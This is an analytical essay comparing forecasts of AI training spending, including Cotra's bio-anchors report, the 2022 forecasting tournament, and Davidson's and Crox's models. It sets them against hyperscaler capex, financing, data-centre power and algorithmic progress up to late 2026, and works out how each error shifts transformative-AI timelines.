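Epoch AI says the companies do not disclose exactly how much of their capex is for AI, but it finds broad support in their earnings calls for the claim that AI is driving the growth. Amazon (2026) comes closest to doing so. Its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion in the year to September 2026, and it attributes the increase primarily to AI.

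Amazon's total is also the easiest to misread, because it includes warehouses and, as D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, robots and satellites. Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for 72% of capex in 2025 and about 65% in the third quarter of 2026. Counting all of Amazon's spending as data centres would have added more than $27 billion to the data-centre total in that quarter. Some of what AWS buys is also for ordinary cloud customers.

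The $152 billion spent in 2022, before ChatGPT had any effect, can serve as a rough estimate of yearly spending on everything other than AI. If that spending stayed constant, AI accounted for about $265 billion in 2025, or 64% of the total, and will account for nearly $580 billion in 2026, or 79%. Non-AI spending may well have grown, which would lower both shares. But the companies were already buying some AI chips in 2022, and they may since have cut back on ordinary servers to buy more of them, which would raise both shares.

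Most of the AI portion does not go into final training runs either, as the compute bills of two laboratories show. Both bills cover computing used during the period, so they are closer to rental or amortised costs than to capex.

| | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute bill | $6.8 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving users | 26% | 27% |
| Research, training and the company's own use | 74% | at least 66% |
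| Final runs of released models | about 7% | not disclosed |

The OpenAI column uses Epoch AI's estimates. The last row uses Denain and Wu's estimate that final runs took 9.6% of research compute, which implies that about two-thirds of OpenAI's bill went on experiments, unreleased models and other research. The Anthropic column is based on the listing documents that Tom's Hardware reported, which leave about 7% of the bill unassigned. Although the two bills are from different companies and about two years apart, serving users took almost the same share of each, so rapid growth in paying customers had evidently not crowded out research.

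The chips needed to train Grok 4 would cost about $3.4 billion to buy, or 0.8% of the four companies' capex in 2025. If xAI used the estimated 246 million chip-hours over three months, it needed about 112,000 H100s, priced here at $30,000 each, including servers and network.

### Capex beside the Manhattan Project

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) put the peak yearly cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of US GDP, well below the 1% that Carey had used. They put the peak of the Apollo programme at 0.8%, counting all NASA funding. In the 2025 economy, these shares equal $122 billion and $244 billion a year.

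| Spending | Share of that year's US GDP |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% |
| Apollo programme, peak year | 0.8% |
| Four companies' capex, 2021 | 0.5% |
| Four companies' capex, 2025 | 1.4% |
| Four companies' capex, 2026, planned | about 2.3% |
| Grok 4's final run, 2025 | 0.0016% |

The 2025 shares use the GDP of $30.5 trillion implied by Berg and Ho's figures, and the 2026 share assumes GDP grows by 5% to $32 trillion. By this measure, the four companies passed the Manhattan Project's peak before ChatGPT existed, when much of their spending went on warehouses and ordinary servers, and passed Apollo's peak in 2024. Moravec's hope in 1998 that market forces would raise more money than any government programme has come true, although he expected household robots to attract it.

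Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP applies to the rental price of one final training run. The capex figure doesn't show that spending has passed this ceiling, because it is the full purchase price of everything that four companies buy in a year, for customers around the world. In 2025 the ceiling was about $305 billion, more than 600 times the cost of Grok 4's run, so it remains untested.

Capex is more relevant to an earlier step in her argument, where she supposed that a government might spend 5% of one year's GDP on a project over five years. The four companies' capex will come to about 3.7% of one year's GDP over 2025 and 2026 alone. An economy can therefore divert that much to computing, at least when the spending serves many paying customers. This doesn't show whether one developer would spend a similar share on a single model.

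Berg and Ho imagine a project in which the US government pools private AI compute and invests at Apollo's rate, $244 billion a year for three years. By their second estimate, based on Nvidia's sales, the project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027 and could use them all in one 100-day run. At $2 per chip-hour, that run would cost about $130 billion, or 0.4% of GDP, which is still below Cotra's ceiling. The four companies already plan to spend about three times Apollo's rate in 2026, but they compete with one another and sell much of the capacity.

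### Who paid

Cotra expected that by about 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one project by drawing on its cash reserves and borrowing against its market value.

The companies have paid for this spending mostly from operating cash flow, the cash their existing businesses bring in each year before any investment, rather than from cash reserves. In 2025 operating cash flow was $140 billion at Amazon, $165 billion at Alphabet, $116 billion at Meta and $161 billion at Microsoft, by Platformonomics' figures. The total of about $580 billion was well above their capex of $416 billion. Each company's operating cash flow in 2025 was larger than the cash reserve Cotra gave for it at the end of 2019, or than her round minimum for that reserve.

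Epoch AI found that operating cash flow at the four companies and Oracle grew by about 23% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while their cash capex grew by about 70% a year. It projected that, if both trends continued, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend at a different date made the projected date one quarter earlier or later.

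This simple extrapolation was about right. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45 billion more than their operations brought in, according to Financial Times figures reported by Finance.ua. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, so the four together were short by about $27 billion. A year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined surplus of $36 billion.

The figures are less stark over a longer period. Fitzgerald calculates that in the twelve months to September the four companies still had $62 billion left after capex, down from $209 billion a year earlier. The capex counted here excludes equipment obtained through finance leases, so it somewhat understates what they took on. But together they could have paid for the year's cash capex without borrowing.

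The surplus was unevenly spread, however:

- Amazon's operations brought in $168 billion over the twelve months, about 80% of what it spent on property and equipment.
- Alphabet's covered about 96% of its capex in the first nine months of 2026.
- Meta's operations brought in $97 billion in the same nine months, according to Meta (2026), more than its capex of $86 billion, although its third quarter was slightly negative.

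Alphabet's shortfall was partly due to timing. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, shows that working capital, including inventory and unpaid customer bills, absorbed $17 billion in the third quarter. Without that, operating cash flow would have exceeded the quarter's $51 billion of capital spending.

Debt has nevertheless become important. LaC News24 reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. This equals about two-fifths of the four companies' capex in the period, but it doesn't mean that debt paid for two-fifths of the data centres. Only the bond total includes Oracle, and companies can also borrow to repay old debt, buy other businesses or build up cash for the following year.

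Capex figures also exclude some borrowing. Meta owns 20% of a $27 billion data-centre project in Louisiana, and other investors own the rest. Meta will lease the site and record the payments as operating costs, so most of the construction cost will never appear in its capex. It has also promised to compensate the other investors if it does not renew the lease, so it still bears much of an owner's risk.

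In 2026 companies also began selling shares, a source of funding that Cotra's estimate did not include. Alphabet raised $12.4 billion from shares and $28.7 billion from notes in the third quarter, and stopped buying back its own stock. Meta launched an offering of about $35 billion in October and plans another of up to $60 billion, though it has warned that the second may not happen. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which sell chips to AI companies, have expressed interest in buying a combined total of up to $5 billion of Meta's shares.

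AI revenue plays a growing part in funding this spending, though it is hard to isolate. AWS sales rose 39% in a year to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft's Azure grew 48%, and Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled, so cloud customers are paying for a good part of the new capacity. Still, Poleg finds in *Hyperscaler capex vs. revenue* that capex at the five companies has grown more than twice as fast as revenue since 2021. Meta has no large cloud business, so it has to earn the money back mainly through advertising and new products. Some of the cloud revenue also comes from AI laboratories that pay with investors' money, and the hyperscalers are among those investors.

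Cotra was right that a few companies could find hundreds of billions of dollars, and if anything she was too cautious about how soon. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion in 2026 alone. She was also right that a handful of executives would make much of the decision, as long as companies could pay from their own profits. Once they need to sell bonds and shares, investors have more say. After the October results, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day and Amazon's fell about 7%, although both companies had also disappointed investors in other ways, such as slower growth in Google's search business. If Bank of America is right that the hyperscalers will spend $163 billion more next year than they bring in, they will depend more on investors.

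Finishing her $100 billion run in three months would take about $680 billion of hardware. That is nearly as much as all four companies together plan to spend in 2026 on everything, including buildings and other assets. They have shown that they can finance such a sum together in one year, but no single company has shown that it could do so alone, or that it would want to.

### Larger sites and their electricity

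A large training run requires enough chips that can work together, as well as money. The power supply of the largest data centre is a rough measure of how many chips can work together. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts (MW).

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) studied 500 systems built between 2019 and 2025. The computing performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost and power use doubled every year. The largest system in March 2025 was xAI's first Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, about $7 billion of hardware and a power requirement of about 300 MW. Doubling 300 MW every year gives about 850 MW by September 2026, slightly less than Colossus 2 requires. Extrapolating the same trend to 2030 gives a system with $200 billion of hardware and a power requirement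 of 9,000 MW.

Site size also limits the cost of a training run. By Berg and Ho's figures, an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 946 MW could power about 675,000 of them. Renting them all for three months to train one model would cost about $3 billion at $2 per GPU-hour. This is six times the cost of Grok 4's run and more than the roughly $1.7 billion that Cotra's path reaches in late 2026. A developer therefore has the physical means to keep up with her forecast.

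Developers do not usually devote a whole site to one run, though. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Sevilla and Edelman discussed Grok 3, which xAI trained on about 80,000 chips when its cluster had between 100,000 and 200,000. Edelman thought using parts of clusters was fairly common, and that companies could speed up the growth of training runs by using whole ones. She did not expect them to do so. Long runs delay the product, and a company that waits can train on better chips with better methods.

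Forecasters of electricity use made different errors from forecasters of AI spending. Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, written before the AI boom, projected that the world's data centres would use about 3,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030 in their expected case, 1,100 TWh in their best case and 7,900 TWh in their worst. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 415 TWh in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, a rise of 17%. At that rate, use would reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030, just below the best case. To reach the expected case, it would have to grow by about 44% a year.

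Masanet and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, explained why such forecasts had been too high. They estimated that data centres used 205 TWh in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010, although the computing done in them had grown more than sixfold. Efficiency gains had offset nearly all of that growth, and the researchers thought further gains could offset the next doubling in computing. The IEA's estimate for 2024 is about twice theirs for 2018, so a forecast of flat electricity use through the 2020s would have been badly wrong. The two estimates use different methods, but that is unlikely to explain a doubling.

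Electricity use has also grown much more slowly than capex, which rose by 66% in 2025. This is partly because AI is only some of what data centres do, and partly because companies pay for land, buildings and chips before a data centre starts running, sometimes years before. At full power, Colossus 2 would use about 8 TWh in a year, less than 2% of the electricity all data centres used in 2025.

### Analysts were too low a year ahead

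Financial analysts' capex forecasts were too low, even though analysts have advantages that the AI forecasters lacked. They follow a few companies closely, can question executives every quarter, and usually have to look only a year or two ahead. Goldman Sachs (2025), in *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026*, reported that the analysts' consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied capex growth of about 20% for the year. Actual growth exceeded 50% both times, so the companies spent at least a quarter more than the consensus implied.

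The pattern has continued into 2026. By December 2025, analysts had raised their consensus forecast for the five hyperscalers' 2026 capital spending to $527 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft alone now plan to spend 37% to 40% more than that.

Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* did better by extending the trend of 70% growth a year, which gave $770 billion for the five companies in 2026. It noted that company statements and analysts' projections pointed to slower growth. On the other four companies' current plans, the group would reach $770 billion if Oracle spent only $30 billion to $50 billion.

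The companies underestimated their own spending too. In January 2026 their plans for the year totalled a little over $640 billion, including an estimate for Microsoft, and by October the total had risen by between 12% and 16%. Alphabet had planned to spend about $75 billion in 2025 and spent $91.5 billion. Analysts who rely on company guidance would repeat some of this error. The companies may have reason to start with a cautious number, since investors often dislike large spending plans.

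Analysts therefore erred in the same direction as the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, over a much shorter period. The superforecasters' forecast was 0.4 times the published outcome after two years, while the analysts' was a quarter too low after one, which means that actual spending was a third higher than they expected. If spending exceeds expectations by a third every year, it is 2.4 times the forecast after three years. The comparison is rough because the two groups were forecasting different quantities, but it suggests that the superforecasters' error for 2024 needs no special explanation, such as ignorance of AI or a badly run tournament, since professional forecasters of technology spending also expected growth to slow down when it did not.

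Analysts' forecasts were not always too low. Microsoft's capex in the third quarter of 2026 was $45.2 billion, less than analysts had predicted, because of late deliveries. Analysts have also become bolder in their longer-term forecasts. S&P Global (2026) reports that they expect the five hyperscalers to account for 52% of capex by S&P 500 companies by 2028, up from 13% in 2020 and 30% in 2025.

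## What the timelines become with the actual figures put in

Spending is one of several factors in a forecast of when somebody can afford to train transformative AI, so working out how many years a spending error adds or removes takes a further calculation. Scott Alexander tried to do this for Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on his blog. He judged that her spending estimates were close and that her main error was about algorithms. By then, other writers had put the tournament forecasts or newer trend estimates into the models.

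### How many years an error is worth

Alexander tabulates Cotra's expectations as yearly growth of 1.4× in spending, 1.3× in FLOP per dollar and 1.3× in the gain from algorithms. Together they raise effective compute about 2.4-fold a year. The time needed to close a gap is then:

> years = log₁₀(gap) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)

With spending growing by 0.374 orders of magnitude a year, a tenfold error in the starting level moves the date by about 2.7 years. Cotra's figure of $1 billion for 2025 was about twice the estimated cost of Grok 4's training run, which moves the date by about ten months. Even if GPT-4.5 cost ten times the superforecasters' median of $35 million for 2024, their error in the starting level would move the date by less than three years.

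Errors in growth rates cost more. Suppose a system needs a million times the effective compute of today's largest run:

| Assumption | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 1.4× | 1.3× | 1.3× | 2.4× | 16 |
| Somewhat faster spending | 1.7× | 1.3× | 1.3× | 2.9× | 13 |
| Spending at the trend Cottier and colleagues found | 2.4× | 1.3× | 1.3× | 4.1× | 10 |
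| Only algorithms corrected | 1.4× | 1.3× | 3× | 5.5× | 8 |
| All the realised rates Alexander uses | 3.6× for spending, prices and run length together | | 3× | 10.7× | 6 |

In this calculation, correcting the spending assumption shortens the timeline by three to six years, and correcting the algorithms assumption shortens it by eight. But this requires every trend to continue for as long as needed. If spending grew 2.4-fold a year for ten years, the cost of a training run would rise from $500 million to a little over $3 trillion, about eight times Cotra's ceiling by then. The reduction from faster spending is therefore the least secure figure in the table.

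### The tournament forecasts in two models

Hadshar replaced Cotra's inputs for spending, compute prices and algorithms with the superforecasters' answers, and left her distribution for the compute requirement alone. The model then gives the probability that somebody can afford the necessary training run:

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
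| Superforecasters, fastest progress | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, slowest progress | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Of the inputs Hadshar changed, the growth rate of spending accounts for the largest part of the forty-year delay, followed by the price of compute. At the new rate, spending doubles only every 8.4 years.

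Hadshar calculated the 8.4-year doubling time from the forecasts for 2024 and 2050, so it misses some faster growth at the start. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was about $100 million, while doubling every 8.4 years from $35 million in 2024 gives only $57 million. That difference amounts to less than a year, so it explains little of the delay.

The superforecasters expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a fixed result every 1.6 years, while Cotra expected each halving to take two to three and a half years. But their question was about image classification, which Cotra thought would improve faster than the broad abilities of a transformative model. Hadshar therefore also tried a halving time of 2.7 years, and the results barely changed.

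That is odd for an input that compounds over decades. If algorithms kept improving at the superforecasters' rate, their figures would give about 10³⁹ FLOP of effective compute in 2070. This is above Cotra's highest median estimate for training a transformative neural network, yet the model's probability for that year is only about 35%. The model must therefore limit the total gain from algorithms. Cotra argued that if the compute requirement is already low, algorithms have less room to reduce it further. Hardware and money then have to supply most of the later growth, so a forecast of nearly flat budgets greatly lowers the probability.

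The second model starts from different evidence. In May 2023 researchers at Epoch AI released the Direct Approach, an interactive model that estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws, the measured relationship between a model's training compute and how well it predicts text. Its default inputs extend historical trends, and Epoch AI did not present them as its overall view. Hadshar put the tournament's answers into this model too:

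| Inputs | Median year | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's defaults | 2036 | 70% | 76% | 80% |
| Tournament experts | 2052 | 49% | 65% | 74% |
| Superforecasters | 2065 | 38% | 53% | 66% |

These are averages of five runs, because the model samples randomly and its results vary slightly. Spending growth was again the largest influence, followed closely by algorithmic progress. The starting level of spending hardly mattered. The experts and Epoch AI both started from $60 million, but the experts' median was 16 years later than Epoch AI's. The experts expected spending to grow by 6% to 20% a year, while Epoch AI assumed 34% to 91%.

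Even Epoch AI's range was too low for the years that followed. The cost of the largest published run grew about 2.6-fold (160%) a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4. With that growth rate, the Direct Approach would presumably give a median before 2036.

The superforecasters' low spending forecasts are also not the main reason they doubted that transformative AI was coming. They gave it a 3.75% probability by 2070, but the two models produce 35% and 53% when given the superforecasters' own forecasts of spending, prices and algorithms. The superforecasters evidently rejected something else in the models, most likely the assumption that enough compute will produce transformative AI. Correcting their spending figures would not have brought their stated timelines close to Cotra's.

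### Davidson's budget and Crox's update

In Cotra's model, spending follows a fixed path whatever AI can do. Tom Davidson, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, published a model in 2023 in which AI that automates some work attracts more investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The central scenario in the interactive version reached full automation of the economy around 2040.

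Davidson built his training budget from three growth rates. World output grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on computing hardware grows 19%, and the share of that hardware used for training grows 55%. Together, these make training spending grow about 1.9× a year. The training share stops growing when it reaches 10%, around 2029 on the original settings, after which spending grows by less than a quarter each year. Davidson also includes a "wake-up", when investors and governments see that advanced AI could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. From then on, the training share more than doubles every year until it reaches its limit.

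Davidson's 1.9× was closer than Cotra's 1.4× to the growth seen so far, though still somewhat low. His wake-up also includes companies spending more once they see what AI can earn, which Cotra handled with a single assumption about incentives.

In 2025 John Crox updated this model with newer data. Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox recalculates it with Epoch AI's numbers. This leaves out half of what Crox did, because he made two changes:

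- He raised the growth of the training share from 55% to 150% a year and algorithmic progress to about 3× a year. These rates moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034.
- He cut the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. On its own, this moved the date to 2032.

With both changes, the model gave a date of late 2028. Crox then assumed slower growth in compute and slower algorithmic progress in his central scenario, partly because each developer would otherwise need hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030. The dates in his scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035 and averaged 2030.

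The second change rests on a judgement about what AI could already do. Davidson had estimated that automating all tasks would take a million times as much effective compute as automating 1% of them. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and could automate about 2.5% of AI research work, then counted up from there. He called this the more debatable of his two changes. Better figures for spending, hardware and algorithms account for about six of the ten years between 2040 and 2030, and the lower compute requirement accounts for much of the rest.

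Crox did not test spending separately from algorithms, but he did test chip supply. If spending on semiconductors grows by 40% a year after the wake-up instead of 19%, the transition to full automation comes only about four months earlier. In the model, AI is doing much of the research by then, and it improves algorithms faster than anyone can build chip factories.

Crox's own estimate of hardware costs was too low. In his central scenario, developers train the leading models of 2027 in data centres that cost about $10 billion to build, but xAI's first Colossus already held about $7 billion of hardware in March 2025. Crox agreed with a reader that the data centres would very probably cost more. He thought the figures might still work for a single run, since GPT-4.5 had cost an estimated $400 million out of OpenAI's roughly $7 billion of compute spending in 2024. But if a final run takes only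 about 5% of a developer's budget, the developer needs a budget about twenty times the cost of the run. Crox accepted that, in that case, he could not use his model to show that developers could afford the path.

### Was Cotra close on spending?

Alexander's verdict that Cotra was "pretty close" on willingness to spend depends on what he compares. He defines willingness to spend as what companies will spend on AI "in the form of chips and data centers", and he lists the growing length of training runs as a separate factor that Cotra ignored. But her figure was the rental cost of a complete run. A run that takes twice as long on the same chips costs twice as much to rent, so her figure already accounted for length.

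Counting run length as part of spending changes the comparison. According to Alexander, real compute, meaning compute before any gain from algorithms, grew 3.6× a year. If FLOP per dollar improved by about 1.3× a year, spending on a run grew by about 2.8×, twice the rate he lists for Cotra. On that basis, her error on spending was nearly as large as her error on algorithms, where the actual 3× was 2.3 times her 1.3×.

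But her 1.4× rate applies only to the years after 2025. For the years before, which supply most of the data, she assumed spending would double every six months, or grow fourfold a year. Spending grew more slowly than that, but her forecast for the compute in the largest run was still close. Alexander made this argument in a reply to a reader, writing that she had got the size of the top model of 2025 almost exactly right. The accuracy of that forecast supports his verdict better than the growth rates in his table do.

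The retrospective also states that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get "3.6x better every year", when the real figure was 10.7×. The rates in Alexander's table multiply to 2.4× for Cotra, and Crox gives about 2.5× for Davidson. Alexander had used 3.6× a few paragraphs earlier for the actual growth in real compute, so he probably carried over the wrong number. With the correct figure, the forecasts were too low by a factor of about 4.5 a year instead of 3. For the years up to 2025, Cotra's inputs imply growth of almost 7× a year, mostly because of the fast growth in spending.

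Her later rate can only now be tested. In early December 2026, the record for a final training run was still Grok 4's $500 million, while her path had reached about $1.7 billion. If the record returns to a trend of 2.4-fold growth a year, measured from Grok 4's release, it will overtake her path around the start of 2027 and reach about $26 billion by the start of 2030, roughly five times what she expected. At her rates of progress, a fivefold difference in spending is equivalent to almost two years of progress.

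Some readers thought *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gave Cotra too little credit here. One argued that ChatGPT's success had changed investment so much that no forecast from 2020 should be blamed for missing what followed. Alexander answered that Cotra's forecast had not depended on ChatGPT. He said she thought companies were being silly not to spend more of their money on compute, and expected them to start within a year or two. Another reader had found the investment section naive in 2020, thinking that Cotra did not distinguish venture capital from the debt markets that such sums would require, but conceded the point because lenders did provide the money.

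### Why algorithms made more difference

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the forecast. She relied mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained leading image classifiers and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. A 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months over seven years.

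Taken at face value, that rate is about 1.7× a year, and the millionfold gain would take a little over 12 years instead of 16. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers had been working directly on the image benchmark, and nobody can work directly on a transformative model that does not exist. In this example, her caution added about four years to the timeline, and relying on the AlexNet measurements added about four more.

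Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, and that progress is faster on harder tasks. A reader asked whether progress at the frontier would also slow once researchers had found the easy improvements there. Alexander thought it would for any fixed level of ability, but was unsure about the frontier as a whole, which keeps moving to new tasks.

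Another reader suggested that algorithmic progress should have its own "willingness to spend" factor, because money also buys researchers and experiments. This makes it harder to separate errors about money from errors about algorithms. In the figures that Denain and Wu collected, final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, and much of the rest went on experiments. A forecaster who gets the final run right but misses the growth of the research budget could therefore underestimate algorithmic progress. Nobody in the exchange estimated how much of the gap this explains.

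Alexander claims that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. As a rough test, the table shows when affordable effective compute reaches 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP with different inputs. With Cotra's own inputs, this happens in 2050, when her model gives a probability of 46%. "Spending corrected" starts from Grok 4's cost and FLOP per dollar in mid-2025 and increases spending 2.4-fold a year up to her ceiling of 1% of GDP. "Algorithms corrected" assumes algorithmic progress of 3× a year from 2020. Her model seems to limit the total gain from algorithms, so the last column shows the effect of an illustrative 10,000-fold limit.

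| Inputs | No limit on algorithms | Limit of 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's own | 2050 | 2050 |
| Spending corrected | 2048 | 2048 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2033 | 2042 |
| Both corrected | 2031 | 2040 |

Alexander is right if algorithmic efficiency can improve without limit. With a limit, correcting the figure for algorithmic progress brings the date forward by eight years instead of seventeen. The unlimited version requires algorithms to become about 2.5 million times more efficient between 2020 and 2033, which a forecaster could reasonably doubt.

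Faster spending hardly changes the date in either column, and the two-year gain comes from Grok 4's better FLOP per dollar. Cotra already assumed that spending would reach its ceiling in the 2040s, so reaching it in about 2033 makes little difference for a system that can't be trained until 2050. It makes much more difference for a system that needs less compute, because the corrected budget buys as much effective compute in 2035 as she expected nearly four years later.

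The ceiling also explains why the tournament forecasts had such a large effect in the opposite direction. A budget that doubles every 8.4 years stays far below 1% of GDP for the rest of the century, so the model loses almost all the growth that Cotra expected from spending. Assuming slower spending growth than she did can delay her median by decades, but assuming faster growth brings it forward very little unless the ceiling also rises.

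### The requirement may matter more than the budget

Kokotajlo objected to putting tournament forecasts into Cotra's model. He wrote that the compute requirement is "by far the biggest cruxy input", and also the most subjective. With a distribution he found reasonable and Cotra's other inputs unchanged, the median was around 2030. A distribution more extreme than hers could make the median arbitrarily late. Because the tournament had no question about the compute requirement, he considered the result only a nice exercise.

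On Cotra's inputs, affordable effective compute is about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, so the middle of his distribution must be roughly a million times lower than the middle of hers. No plausible correction to the spending figures is that large, since the whole range from GPT-3's cost to 1% of US GDP is a factor of about 100,000.

Hadshar agreed that the requirement was more subjective and mattered more to the result. But she pointed out that the other inputs are negligible only under a distribution like Kokotajlo's. Under Cotra's distribution, adopting the superforecasters' inputs moves the forecast from 2050 to about 2090.

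Another reply in the same discussion argued that the requirement looked decisive to Kokotajlo because he and Cotra roughly agreed on everything else. If he adopted the tournament's spending figures, which had almost no growth, his timelines would lengthen noticeably. The reply added that forecasters who shared his view of the requirement would also have forecast higher spending, since a company that believes transformative AI is within reach has more reason to pay for it. This last argument seems right, so combining one person's requirement with another's spending forecast can give a date that neither would defend.

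Faster growth also means that disagreements about the requirement shift the timeline by fewer years. Cotra's lowest and highest median estimates for a neural network differ by a factor of ten million. Covering that gap takes almost 19 years at her rates of progress, but less than seven at 10.7× a year.

Alexander thinks the choice among Cotra's anchors mattered little, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model trained on tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the estimate. This is compatible with Kokotajlo's objection, since he wanted to move the middle of the distribution and removing both ends leaves the middle in place.

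The middle may have been badly anchored. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a criticism from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had assumed that machine learning in 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons between other human inventions and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. Most of these comparisons have little to do with machine learning in 2020, and Schneider-Joseph argued that they would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

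If so, the year from which Cotra counts algorithmic progress is partly arbitrary. At her own rate of 1.3× a year, moving that year by ten changes the requirement about fourteenfold and the date by three years. At 3× a year, the same move changes the requirement almost 60,000-fold. Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress therefore makes the choice of base year far more important, and no later data on spending can settle which year to use. Alexander found the criticism interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

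Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the requirement for a different reason. He had argued that a new method could make Cotra's calculation obsolete, even if it stayed within deep learning, provided that it cut costs by more than half every two years. In a reply to the retrospective, he said that reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning and using more compute when a model answers were examples. Alexander had not thought these were large enough to qualify, and he edited his text in response. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which fits Yudkowsky's view that better AI need not come from a bigger training run. One objection is that extra compute per answer soon becomes expensive, so it may give a large gain once without changing the long-run trend.

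A last group of replies doubted that correcting a single input would have changed what Cotra published. One reader suspected that social pressure had partly fixed the answer in advance, and that if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted another input to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had little choice, because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed. The reader pointed to her 2022 revision, where several changes shortened her timelines by ten years, none of them simply a faster rate for algorithms. The reader's suspicion is almost impossible to test, but the revision shows that she could have reached an earlier date in 2020 with the same budget by reasoning differently about what the system had to do.
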